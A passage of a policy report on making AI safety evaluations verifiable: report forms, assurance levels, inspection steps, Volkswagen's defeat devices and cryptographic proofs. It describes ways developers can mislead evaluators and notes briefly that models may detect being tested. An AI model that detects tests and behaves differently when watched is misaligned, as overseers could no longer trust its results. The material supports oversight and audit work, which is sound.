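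The information has to appear in the report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives human scores but the company's report omits them, the company gets no credit for them. This is a good rule for a regulator to copy. In its report on o3, for instance, OpenAI used a laboratory benchmark that it had changed from multiple choice to open questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but it also meant that the scores in the original paper were for a different test.

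Reed and colleagues (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to compare the reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM, so the comparison cannot show whether companies report more once they have a checklist.

McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can satisfy every STREAM criterion while describing a badly flawed evaluation, provided it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. A high score therefore does not mean that the evaluation was good or that the model is safe. STREAM covers only benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues expect that it could easily extend to other risks such as cyberattacks.

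No law requires companies to use STREAM, but it could gain some legal force in California, where SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. A developer that promised STREAM reports in its framework might have to deliver them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cautions that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

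### A report form, filled in for M

A form can be too open or too rigid. Companies use the G7-backed Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework to describe how they manage AI risks. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) found that its flexibility let very different organisations take part but made their reports harder to compare. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute and published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), warns that overly rigid approaches can encourage gaming. A reasonable compromise is to fix the headings and let evaluators write freely beneath them.

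Most of the headings below are based on these texts. ISED's list includes the purpose, the method, the configuration, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. STREAM's checklist includes the number of runs and the evidence behind the conclusion, but it has no entry for conflicts of interest or for access the company refused, so a regulator should add both. The specimen continues the example of an outside firm that sent M 2,000 requests.

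| Field | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | M, with its release safeguards, gives usable help with fewer than 1% of requests in the defined class |
| Version | Version 3, with the filters in place on 3 November 2026 |
| Boundary | Public chat service; single requests in English; no web access; no ability to run code |
| Plan fixed beforehand | Lodged with the regulator on 12 October: 2,000 different requests, one attempt each; claim supported if the 95% upper bound is below 1% |
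| Changes to the plan | The company changed a filter on 30 October. The evaluator stopped run 1, wrote new requests to replace the 640 already sent, and started again |
| Access received | Version 3 with safeguards, and the filters' responses, for 20 working days |
| Access refused | Records of the company's own 500 requests. Reason given: trade secrets |
| All runs | Pilot: no usable answers to 50 requests. Run 1: 9 to 640. Run 2: 4 to 2,000 |
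| Uncertainty | Run 2: upper bound 0.46%, or 0.72% after allowing for usable answers that the scoring software may have missed |
| Conflicts of interest | The company paid a fixed fee in advance. One tester worked there until 2024 and did not score answers |
| Not assessed | Repeated attempts; other languages; ability without safeguards; whether the company used the first 640 requests to adjust its filter; proof that version 3 gave the answers |
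| Company's comments | The filter change was routine and unrelated to the test |
| Verdicts | Claim: supported within the boundary. Company's own figure of 0.4%: insufficient evidence |
| Valid until | Any change to the version, filters or tools; 3 May 2027 at the latest |

The row on runs is the most revealing. In run 1, M gave usable answers to 1.4% of requests, above the limit. After the company changed a filter, the rate fell to 0.2%. A report with only the final result would have been accurate but would have left out the first result and the filter change. The company may have fixed a real weakness for every customer. It may also have seen the first 640 requests on its own servers and adjusted the filter to block similar ones. The evaluator was right to replace those requests, but if the same people wrote the new ones in the same style, M could still do better on them than on requests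 written by other people. An official who saw this row would ask for the company's records of the filter change.

The second uncertainty figure is based on a check in which the scoring software identified 80 of 100 answers known to be usable. The evaluator calculated each of the two margins of error at 97.5% confidence, so that both hold with at least 95% confidence.

A blank under "access refused" could mean that the company refused nothing or that the evaluator never asked. The form should require one of three entries: what the company refused, "nothing refused", or "nothing further requested". An official who sees the last entry should ask why the evaluator requested nothing more.

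The company can use its comments to correct factual errors without rewriting the findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a structured opportunity for such comments. The report form should place them next to the evaluator's text.

If an evaluation informs a release decision, STREAM also calls for the report to state how long the company allowed for interpreting the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed about what they meant. A company that released M one day after receiving the results probably did not give them much thought.

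### Why evaluators need a third verdict

The specimen gives two verdicts, and the second is "insufficient evidence". The evaluator never saw the records of the company's 500 requests, so it cannot say whether the company measured its 0.4% properly. If the form offered only "supported" and "not supported", the evaluator would have to vouch for a test it had not examined or imply that the company had made a mistake. An evaluator that hopes to keep the client would probably choose "supported".

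Some tests can also show that a model lacks an ability but not that it has one. McCaslin and colleagues describe a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems on which novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert ability, because the test is much easier than real laboratory work. One that scores higher may or may not have that ability, so the evaluators have to test further. If only two verdicts were available, a company could describe the higher score as "no danger found" and a critic could describe it as "danger found", and both would be wrong.

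The consequences should depend on why the evidence is insufficient:

- If the sample was too small, the company can pay for more requests and try again.
- If the company refused access, the regulator should treat the claim as unproven until the company provides it.
- If nobody yet has a suitable method, the regulator has to decide whether to allow the use anyway, and should say publicly that it is doing so without a reliable test.

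If the evidence is insufficient, a company that needs to show its system is within a limit has not done so, and a regulator that wants to fine the company for exceeding the limit has not proved its case. The law should say who bears the burden of proof for each decision, because otherwise both sides will claim that the inconclusive result favours them.

Evaluators could misuse the third verdict to avoid offending anyone. To discourage this, the form can include a field for the evidence that would settle the question. For the company's 0.4%, an evaluator might write "the records of all 500 requests and two days to read them". An evaluator who cannot name any evidence has probably not thought hard enough about the claim.

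### Limited, reasonable and higher levels of assurance

Accountants have long distinguished between levels of assurance, and the same distinction applies to a report like the specimen. Under the international standard ISAE 3000, a practitioner can give limited or reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, mostly asking questions and looking for inconsistencies, and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of error to a low level and concludes that the statement is correct in all material respects.

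For M, a practitioner giving limited assurance might interview the testers, compare the plan with the report and read 50 of the logged answers. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would also need evidence that version 3 gave the answers, independent scores for a large sample and a search for missing runs. A company could advertise either as "independently assured", so a law should specify the level it requires. Limited assurance may be enough to confirm that a company followed its testing policy. It seems too weak for a claim that lets the company release a dangerous model, because a practitioner who checks less is less likely to find problems.

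*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine more of the company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. At lower levels, they can mainly describe one system.

| Level | What distinguishes it | Status in January 2026 |
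|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Recommended as the starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader view of its risks | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

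The specimen would belong near the bottom of this scale because its evaluator examined only one system and relied on the company to say which version answered. The result could still be correct, but a company that wanted to deceive the evaluator could have sent the requests to a more cautious model.

Limited or reasonable assurance describes how much work supports a conclusion about a particular statement, while an AAL describes how much access the auditors had to the company and how much they had to take on trust. Neither scale measures safety, so auditors could complete an AAL-2 audit and conclude with great confidence that M is dangerous.

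The AALs remain a proposal. Brundage and colleagues note that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim, and several of the 48 authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from more auditing. A law requiring AAL-4 today could not be met, because nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level. A legislator could reasonably require auditors to state which assumptions they took on trust, which would be useful whether or not the four levels are widely adopted.

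### What the public, the regulator and other evaluators see

Publishing the full report on M would hand attackers a list of requests that defeat its filters. It would also contaminate the test for later models. But a report that only the company can read gives the public no reason to trust it. ISED's answer is to give different readers different versions. For M, these might be:

| Reader | What the reader gets | What the evaluator or regulator holds back |
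|---|---|---|
| The public | The completed form, how the evaluator wrote and checked the requests, invented examples, and a note wherever something is missing | The requests, the successful attacks and genuine trade secrets |
| The regulator | The full report, all the requests and answers, the logs, and the company's reasons for refusing access | Nothing |
| Other approved evaluators | The method, the scoring instructions and a sample of the requests, under security rules | Trade secrets they do not need to repeat the test |
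| The company | The findings and, promptly, the successful attacks, so that it can fix them | The unsuccessful requests, which the evaluator may use again |

The last row depends on the contract. Because M runs on the company's servers, the contract has to forbid the company from keeping the evaluator's requests or training on them. Even then, the evaluator should write many new requests for each test. ISED warns that evaluators can substantially reduce contamination only by withholding a large share of their test items, because a developer can use the published items to generate similar training material.

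Other evaluators matter because they are the most likely to notice a mistake. A journalist can see that the specimen's filter changed halfway through the test, but only another specialist with the scoring instructions could discover that the software had misclassified working attack code as harmless text.

When the public version leaves something out, someone outside the company should confirm that the missing part exists and supports the conclusion. STREAM lets a company withhold hazardous details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that party's statement about them. Brundage and colleagues likewise suggest redacted reports for the public and full ones for the company's board and executives, but they would give regulators the full report only "in some cases". That is too weak for an evaluation required by law,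 because a regulator that relies on M's result should always be able to read the full report.

Governments can be as secretive as companies. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project that followed a lawsuit. Some details of a classified cyber test have to stay secret, but an agency could still publish a form like the specimen with the successful attacks and classified thresholds removed. People could then at least see which version the agency had tested and what it had left out.

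### Whether it is too early for standards

Many specialists doubt that the field is ready for a standard. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that most existing standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose systems and address narrower ones. They also find that there is no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI and that some emerging safety practices conflict with established risk management. If a committee fixed today's methods in a standard, companies might keep using them for years after researchers had found better ones, and would have a legal excuse for doing so.

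The slow pace of formal standards makes this worse. More than ten months after the comment period closed, NIST's testing standard was still an outline, and the international negotiations had not begun. Models changed a great deal in that time, so a standard that takes several years to agree on could describe tests for systems nobody uses any more.

This is a strong objection to standardising test methods, and NIST accepts it in its own outline, but it is much weaker against standardising reports. A rule that evaluators must disclose all their runs makes sense even if nobody knows the best way to attack M. It also helps the science, because researchers can compare methods only if they know which ones evaluators used. McCaslin and colleagues cite precedents from medicine and machine learning. The CONSORT guidelines specify how researchers should report clinical trials, but not which drug to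 test or what result to expect, and machine learning conferences use checklists to make results easier to reproduce.

TechNet (2025), an association of technology companies, praised NIST for proposing a general framework rather than prescribing methods. But in the same letter it asked for a shared library of precisely defined metrics, a common scale for the severity of failures, and a more prominent place for adversarial testing, which would make the standard considerably more specific. These requests make sense for companies, since a developer that faces several regulators would rather produce one set of numbers than a different set for each.

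A severity scale would improve the specimen, which counts every usable answer as one failure. TechNet suggests adapting the system security specialists use to score software flaws. Until evaluators agree on a scale, the form can include a one-sentence description of each failure, which is practical when there are only four.

Waiting is also risky because the laws have deadlines. Illinois requires annual audits from 2028, and the companies in the White House accord are to hire auditors by the end of 2026. Without a common report form, each company and its auditor will design their own, and the first ones will probably become customary. A regulator that introduces a common form later will have to persuade companies to abandon forms they like.

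Even with a reporting standard, filing reports can become a routine, with nobody reading them. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* notes that people often develop AI standards without a formal way to measure their adoption. The NIST (2026) report it covers proposes a way to evaluate whether AI standards achieve their goals. To evaluate a report form, a regulator could repeat a random sample of the reported tests each year and check whether results from complete reports are easier to reproduce than those from incomplete ones. The regulator could then remove fields that never affect a decision and add fields to catch failures the form did not reveal. A legislator could write this review into the law and have the form expire after three years unless the regulator renews it.

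## Checking by inspection that tests were run and reported honestly

The completed form for M lists a pilot and two runs. An official reading it cannot tell whether there was a third run that went badly, or whether version 3 really gave the answers. To find out, somebody has to inspect the records, repeat some of the work and talk to the people who did it.

### How a report can mislead

A misleading report on M would probably involve at least one of these problems:

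- Nobody ran the test. The evaluator sent 300 requests and reported 2,000, or reused the results for version 2.
- A different model answered. The company passed the evaluator's requests to a more cautious model than the one it sells.
- The report leaves out failed runs.
- The company trained M on the test requests, so M refuses those and few others.
- Somebody altered the records, for example by changing "usable" to "refused" in a few rows of a spreadsheet.
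- The wording outruns the result. The evaluator found a low rate for single requests in English, and the company advertises that M "is useless to hackers".

A case of the second kind emerged in April 2025, when Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Willison (2025) quotes the ranking's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the listed model was a version customised to suit human preferences. The operators blamed Meta's interpretation of their policy and did not accuse it of lying. An inspector often cannot tell carelessness from dishonesty, but the checks are the same for both.

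### The inspector's procedure

The inspector takes seven steps, in this order.

| Step | What it is likely to catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Have the plan registered before testing | Pass marks or analyses changed afterwards; registered runs that disappear | Runs that nobody registered; invented results |
| 2. Have all logs preserved | Failed runs left out; later alterations, if an outsider holds a copy | Logs that were false from the start |
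| 3. Trace reported figures to raw records | Tests that nobody ran; altered totals; wording that outruns the result | Forged records that agree with one another |
| 4. Repeat a sample of the tests | Invented or altered results | Training on the test items; a substitute model that is still in place |
| 5. Use items the company has not seen | Training on the test items | Special treatment of anyone the company knows to be a tester |
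| 6. Test the released product unannounced | A substitute model; special treatment of testers | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| 7. Interview staff | Any of the six problems, if somebody talks | Whatever the staff do not know or agree to hide |

The order matters because an inspector can trace a figure only to logs the company kept, and can notice a missing run only if there is evidence that it took place. The same procedure applies to the work of outside evaluators, who can also invent results.

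### Registering the plan

The plan the tester files with the regulator must specify what happens if the tester abandons a run and starts again. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI research agents, has the evaluator fix the total permitted chance of a false pass in advance. Every audit that starts uses up part of that total, even if nobody finishes it.

M's evaluator stopped run 1 after 640 requests. Under such a rule, both runs would have shared the usual 5% allowance. If the plan gave each run half, the evaluator would calculate the upper bound for run 2 at 97.5% confidence, which gives 0.51% instead of 0.46%. M would still pass easily, but a company that kept restarting until it got a good run would have less of the allowance left each time.

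The plan should also cover what will be reported. Under *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, testers commit in advance to the comparisons, subgroups and measures of uncertainty they will publish, then record when and why they departed from the plan. If a company promised results for ten kinds of cyberattack and published only the eight that went well, readers could see that two were missing.

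Medicine provides some evidence of what registration can do. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did.

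All of the later trials had registered with ClinicalTrials.gov, the public registry, before publication, and none of the earlier ones had. Registration required researchers to name their main outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health, so nearly half could have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards.

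This before-and-after comparison cannot show that registration caused the fall, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. It covers only 55 trials, and several things changed at about the same time. Ordinary heart care had improved by 2000, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones themselves. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. For example, the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed.

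Some of the later trials may also have registered when they were well under way. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it had registered before publication, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding in the 1990s. An AI regulator can expect fewer impressive results once companies have to register their plans, but should not expect a fall from 57% to 8%.

### Private tests on a public ranking

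Registration does little about tests a company runs privately before it registers one. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows how such private testing can work. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had tested several unreleased variants at once and published only the score of the one they preferred. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

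To see how much this choice mattered, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking and had complained to the operators about how seldom its models appeared. They disclose this in the paper.

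Arena disputed much of the study. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit variants, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. The error ranges of the two identical models overlapped, so their scores were not evidence of a real difference. Arena also objected that the study's simulations of the benefit of private testing relied on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expected even that to disappear as new users voted on the released model.

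Arena is right that a 17-point gap is within the noise. But a company that can pick the higher of two scores benefits from that noise, so the overlap does not resolve the complaint. The new votes are better evidence against it, because they amount to a fresh test after the company has made its choice.

Arena has since tightened its rules. In September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), it began marking the score of a model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people had voted on the released version. Arena's policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires companies that want a score listed at launch for a model available early on Arena to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

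However, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, still allows the central practice, in which companies test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published permanently.

A company needs private experiments to find out which version of M is safest, so a regulator has no reason to forbid them. But the regulator should rely only on a new test run that starts after the company has settled on a version, and should ask how many variants the company tried first.

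### Preserving the logs

The logs have to let an outsider reconstruct each run. *Evaluation Cards* calls for recording the model and tool versions, every failure and retry, and a full trace of what happened.

The version of the test software also matters. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the test itself caused false verdicts that later disappeared, although the system under test had not changed. Each log automatically records which version of the test code produced it and whether that code contained unsaved changes. The researchers then recorded hashes of the logs, short codes that no longer match if somebody edits a file. When M's failure rate falls from 1.4% in run 1 to 0.2% in run 2, an inspector with logs like these can see whether the scoring code changed along with the filter.

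These checks don't help if the company can delete the logs. In 2015, as Volkswagen prepared to admit that it had cheated on emissions tests, about 40 employees of the company and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents. The company later recovered many of them, according to its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. Because deleted logs may not be recoverable, a regulator can require the tester to send a copy of the logs, or at least their hashes, to someone outside the company at the end of each day.

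### Tracing the figures, and how many records to check

An inspector can trace results in two directions. One is to start from the report's "4 failures in 2,000", ask for the list of all 2,000 requests, count them, and read the answers for the four failures and some of the rest, which exposes figures that no test supports. The inspector can also look for tests the report leaves out by finding periods in the company's usage records when M received large batches of cyberattack requests, then checking whether those batches appear in the report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power, which could reveal a run even if the team had thrown away the results.

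An inspector may not have time to read every record, because the log of a single practice break-in can fill many pages. Suppose the company reports that M failed all 200 attempts at one break-in, but staff changed ten successes into failures. If the inspector checks 20 records at random, the chance that the first is genuine is 190/200, the chance that the second is also genuine is 189/199, and so on. Multiplying the 20 fractions gives a 34% chance that all are genuine, so the inspector has about a 66% chance of finding at least one false record.

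In general, if F of N records are false and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − C(N − F, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Records checked, out of 200 | 10 false, and the inspector recognises each one | 10 false, and the inspector recognises half | 1 false, and the inspector recognises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66% | 40% | 10% |
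| 50 | 95% | 74% | 25% |

The first column of results is based on the assumption that inspectors recognise every false record they look at. That is reasonable if staff changed only the score, because the successful attack is still in the log. If they also replaced the log with one from a failed attempt, the record looks genuine. The inspector then needs a second source that the test team did not control, such as the server's own log or a cloud provider's bill.

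The main weakness of random checks, shown in the last column, is that they can easily miss a small number of changed records. In the company's own test, M failed on two of 500 requests, one too many to support the claim of "fewer than 1%". Changing a single record would have made the results support the claim, and a random check of 50 records would find that change only 10% of the time. When so few changes could reverse the verdict, the inspector should have independent software score all 500 answers and then read every answer where the software and the report disagree, which is practical because chat answers are short.

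The inspector should choose the sample after the company has handed over the complete set of records, so that nobody can tidy up the chosen ones first. If a record turns out to be false, the inspector should check many more before deciding whether it was a mistake.

### Repeating the test with old and new items

Re-performance means that someone else repeats a reported test to see whether the result holds. It requires the same version of the model with the same settings, so the company has to keep a working copy of that version after it releases the next one.

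The results will rarely match exactly, because M may answer the same request differently each time. Suppose the company falsely reports 200 failures in a row when M's true success rate is 5%. In 50 new attempts, M would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. But one success would not prove the report false. A model with a true success rate of 1.5% has about a 5% chance of failing 200 times in a row, in which case the report would be honest, and it would still succeed at least once in 50 new attempts about half the time. The inspector should decide beforehand how many successes would justify a full investigation.

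If the company trained M on the test requests, repeating them will only reproduce the misleading result, so the inspector also needs new requests from outside experts. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* adds the precaution that the evaluator keeps the final scores sealed until the developer can no longer change which result it submits.

New requests reduce this problem but may not eliminate it, because a company can also train on similar material. Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items with answers judged by an AI model, so the experiment does not show how such training would affect the public ranking. This is fair, but many safety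 benchmarks are also fixed sets with automated judges.

To find out what M learned from, an inspector has to look at its training. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that this requires access to the systems that train the model and observation of the staff who design and run them. Searching the training data for the test requests is a good start, but it can miss paraphrases.

### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

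The argument for unannounced tests rests largely on the Volkswagen case. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, hired West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), who worked on the study, the ICCT wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. The university tested the cars between March and May 2013. The project award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

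The researchers fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five routes in California that covered motorways, cities and hills. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on motorways. Two of the cars then went through the official test cycle at a laboratory run by the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator.

In the laboratory, both cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* The third car mostly stayed within the limit on the road but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural routes. Its results suggested that a diesel car could meet the standard in most ordinary driving.

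Both high-emitting cars were Volkswagens with the software that cut pollution only during the official test. Engineers later made the detection more precise by having the software check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, which nobody does on a test rig. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars with such software in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

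Official tests had missed all of this. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains that American manufacturers had to test cars both before and after production, and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. Neither programme indicated a problem. The European system, which relied more on government testing before sale, also missed the software. More tests of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the software would have detected those as well.

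The road tests did not show why the emissions were so high. Volkswagen employees gave regulators false technical explanations for more than 18 months before the company admitted the truth in September 2015. California then changed its own test methods. In a November letter to the company, CARB (2015) reported that tests with unusual cycles had shown the same behaviour in an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with larger engines. On the day of the letter, Volkswagen publicly denied that those engines had illegal software, but 17 days later Audi admitted to the EPA that they did.

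### Unannounced tests of an AI system

An inspector could test M in much the same way by opening ordinary customer accounts that the company cannot link to the regulator. The inspector would send cyberattack requests mixed with everyday ones from these accounts and compare M's failure rate with the reported one. If M gives usable help with cyberattacks far more often to these accounts than it did to the evaluator, the company would need to explain the difference.

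AI systems make this harder than cars do. A car's owner can drive it anywhere without telling the manufacturer, but every request to M passes through the company's servers. The company may close an account that sends many cyberattack requests, which ends the test, but the inspector should record the closure as a working safeguard. Sending a few requests from each of many accounts would avoid closure, but the test would then measure M's refusals and filters without the account monitoring, and the inspector should state this in the report.

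M may also detect a test even if no programmer intended it to, as other models have. Test requests that copy the style of real users are therefore better than tidy ones from a benchmark.

### Interviewing the people who ran the tests

Volkswagen's deception began to come out on 19 August 2015, when an employee told CARB that certain cars treated their emissions differently on a test rig and on the road. The employee ignored a script that supervisors had approved for the meeting to keep the software secret. Engineers had raised objections inside the company as early as 2006, and a supervisor had told them, in effect, to go ahead and not get caught. A private interview with one of those engineers might have saved years of investigation.

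For M, the inspector should talk separately to the people who sent the requests, maintained the filters and wrote the report, without their managers in the room. Open questions work best. The inspector could ask who decided to change the filter on 30 October, whether that person had seen the results of run 1, and whether anyone tested a version that is missing from the form. If several people give the same answer in nearly the same words, they may have rehearsed it.

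Interviews are weak evidence by themselves, because people forget things, protect friends and sometimes hold grudges. They are mainly useful for helping the inspector decide where to look. If an engineer remembers "a bad run in early October", the inspector can check the server logs from that period.

### What a government would need

A small inspection team could do much of this. For M, it would need someone who can read logs and test code, a penetration tester to judge the answers, a statistician, and a lawyer for disputes over access. If each transcript of a practice break-in takes two hours to read, checking 50 takes 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks of one person's time. An agency could borrow the penetration tester from another department, but it should permanently employ someone who understands the logs so that it doesn't depend on the company to explain them.

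The computing cost depends on the test. Repeating 2,000 chat requests is cheap. Repeating 200 attempts at each of 40 practice break-ins takes 8,000 long sessions, which would cost $160,000 at an assumed $20 each. Repeating only 50 attempts at each of five randomly chosen break-ins would cost $5,000. A law can make the company pay for the computing, but the regulator should control the accounts and choose the tests.

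Full audits cost more. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) cites an American business group's estimate of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" and another group's reply that this is small compared with the cost of developing a system. That reply is convincing for a frontier developer but less so for a small firm with one product, so regulators should reserve full audits for claims with serious consequences.

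Legal access is probably the hardest part. Volkswagen's plea agreement, which required an independent monitor to oversee the company for three years, contains some useful wording. The Justice Department chose the monitor from candidates Volkswagen proposed. Volkswagen had to give the monitor access to any documents, facilities and employees that the monitor reasonably requested and that fell within the monitor's remit. If they could not settle a dispute over access, the company had to describe in writing what it was withholding and give the legal basis. Volkswagen could not hire the monitor or the monitor's firm for at least two years after the monitorship ended.

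Two features of that agreement would not suit routine AI inspections. The monitor had up to 120 days to start the first review and another 150 to report, by which time an AI company could have released several new models. Volkswagen had also agreed to plead guilty, and a legislature may hesitate to impose the same terms on a company not suspected of wrongdoing.

A law could address the second problem by granting powers in two stages. Every company that relies on a test result would have to register its test plan, keep the logs and the tested version for a fixed period, and accept spot checks and unannounced tests. If the inspector found a serious discrepancy, the inspector would gain further powers, including private interviews with staff and access to records held by cloud providers. The law would also have to override any customer terms that forbid testing, since an inspector using an ordinary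 account would otherwise breach them.

Outsiders need some protection too, because a university and a non-governmental organisation found what two government testing systems had missed. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal "safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established practices. A university with this protection could test M on its own initiative and report a suspicious result to the regulator.

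A regulator that finds a discrepancy must be able to get an explanation from the developer. Volkswagen's disclosure in August 2015 came after American regulators had threatened not to certify its 2016 models, which it could not sell without certification. No American AI law or agreement now in force requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, so a regulator who found a similar discrepancy in M would have much less leverage.

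## Using cryptography and secure hardware to prove a result

Inspectors can check a great deal about M, but only if the company opens its records. The completed report form still lacks proof that version 3 gave the answers. Some technical methods can provide that proof without revealing the model to the regulator or the test to the company.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the difficulty as a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep secret. The company wants to protect M's weights, the numbers that training produced, because anyone who copies them has copied M. The evaluator wants to keep its requests private. It also needs to know exactly which version answered, which the company may prefer to leave vague.

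The evaluator is usually the one who compromises. For example, OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" version of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, because using the fully private questions would have meant sending them through OpenAI's servers.

### Hash commitments

A hash is a short code computed from a file, typically 64 characters long however large the file is. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, or to reconstruct a large secret file from its hash. The owner can therefore publish the hash today, keep the file secret, and later show that the file has not changed.

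For M, this would work as follows:

1. On 3 November the company puts version 3's weights, standing instructions, filters and settings into one package and files its hash with the regulator.
2. The evaluator adds a long random number to each of its 2,000 requests and hashes each one. It then hashes the list of 2,000 codes and files that single code before sending any requests.
3. After the test, an inspector at the company's offices hashes the package again, and the regulator does the same with the evaluator's requests.
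4. If both codes match the ones on file, neither the package nor the requests have changed.

The evaluator can later show another expert 50 of the requests, together with the full list of codes, to prove that those 50 were in the original set. The random numbers prevent the expert from working out the other requests by hashing likely guesses.

If the company changed a filter halfway through the test, as it did on 30 October, the package's hash would no longer match. Correcting a spelling mistake in the standing instructions would also cause a mismatch, so the company should hash each part separately as well to show which one changed.

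Hashing a one-terabyte model would take only about 17 minutes on a computer that reads a gigabyte per second. But a matching hash shows only that the package is unchanged, so a different model could still have answered.

Governments can bind themselves in the same way. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that a public grant agency sign and publish hashes of its approved model, scoring rubric, prompt and software before judging any applications. The agency could not then quietly change its criteria.

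### Signed, append-only logs

People also need to agree on when a hash was filed. In an append-only log, every entry includes the hash of the previous entry, and the log's keeper signs each one. If someone later alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in entry 41. Once run 1, with its nine failures in 640 requests, was in such a log, nobody could remove it unnoticed.

The keeper could still rewrite everything from entry 40 onwards, or show different logs to different people. To detect this, several outsiders should regularly save the latest code and compare their copies. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose forged website certificates, so the method works on a very large scale. It cannot show whether an entry was true when it was recorded.

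### Secure hardware

Some chips can prove which program they are running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The program runs in a secure enclave, a protected area that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the owner of the data centre cannot read it.

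Before anyone sends data to the enclave, the chip signs a hash of the software inside, producing a statement called an attestation. Each side checks that the hash matches the program they agreed on. Each side also sends the chip a new random number to include in the attestation, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. The hash means little unless people know what the program does, so as much of the software as possible should be public, and outsiders should be able to rebuild it and get the same hash.

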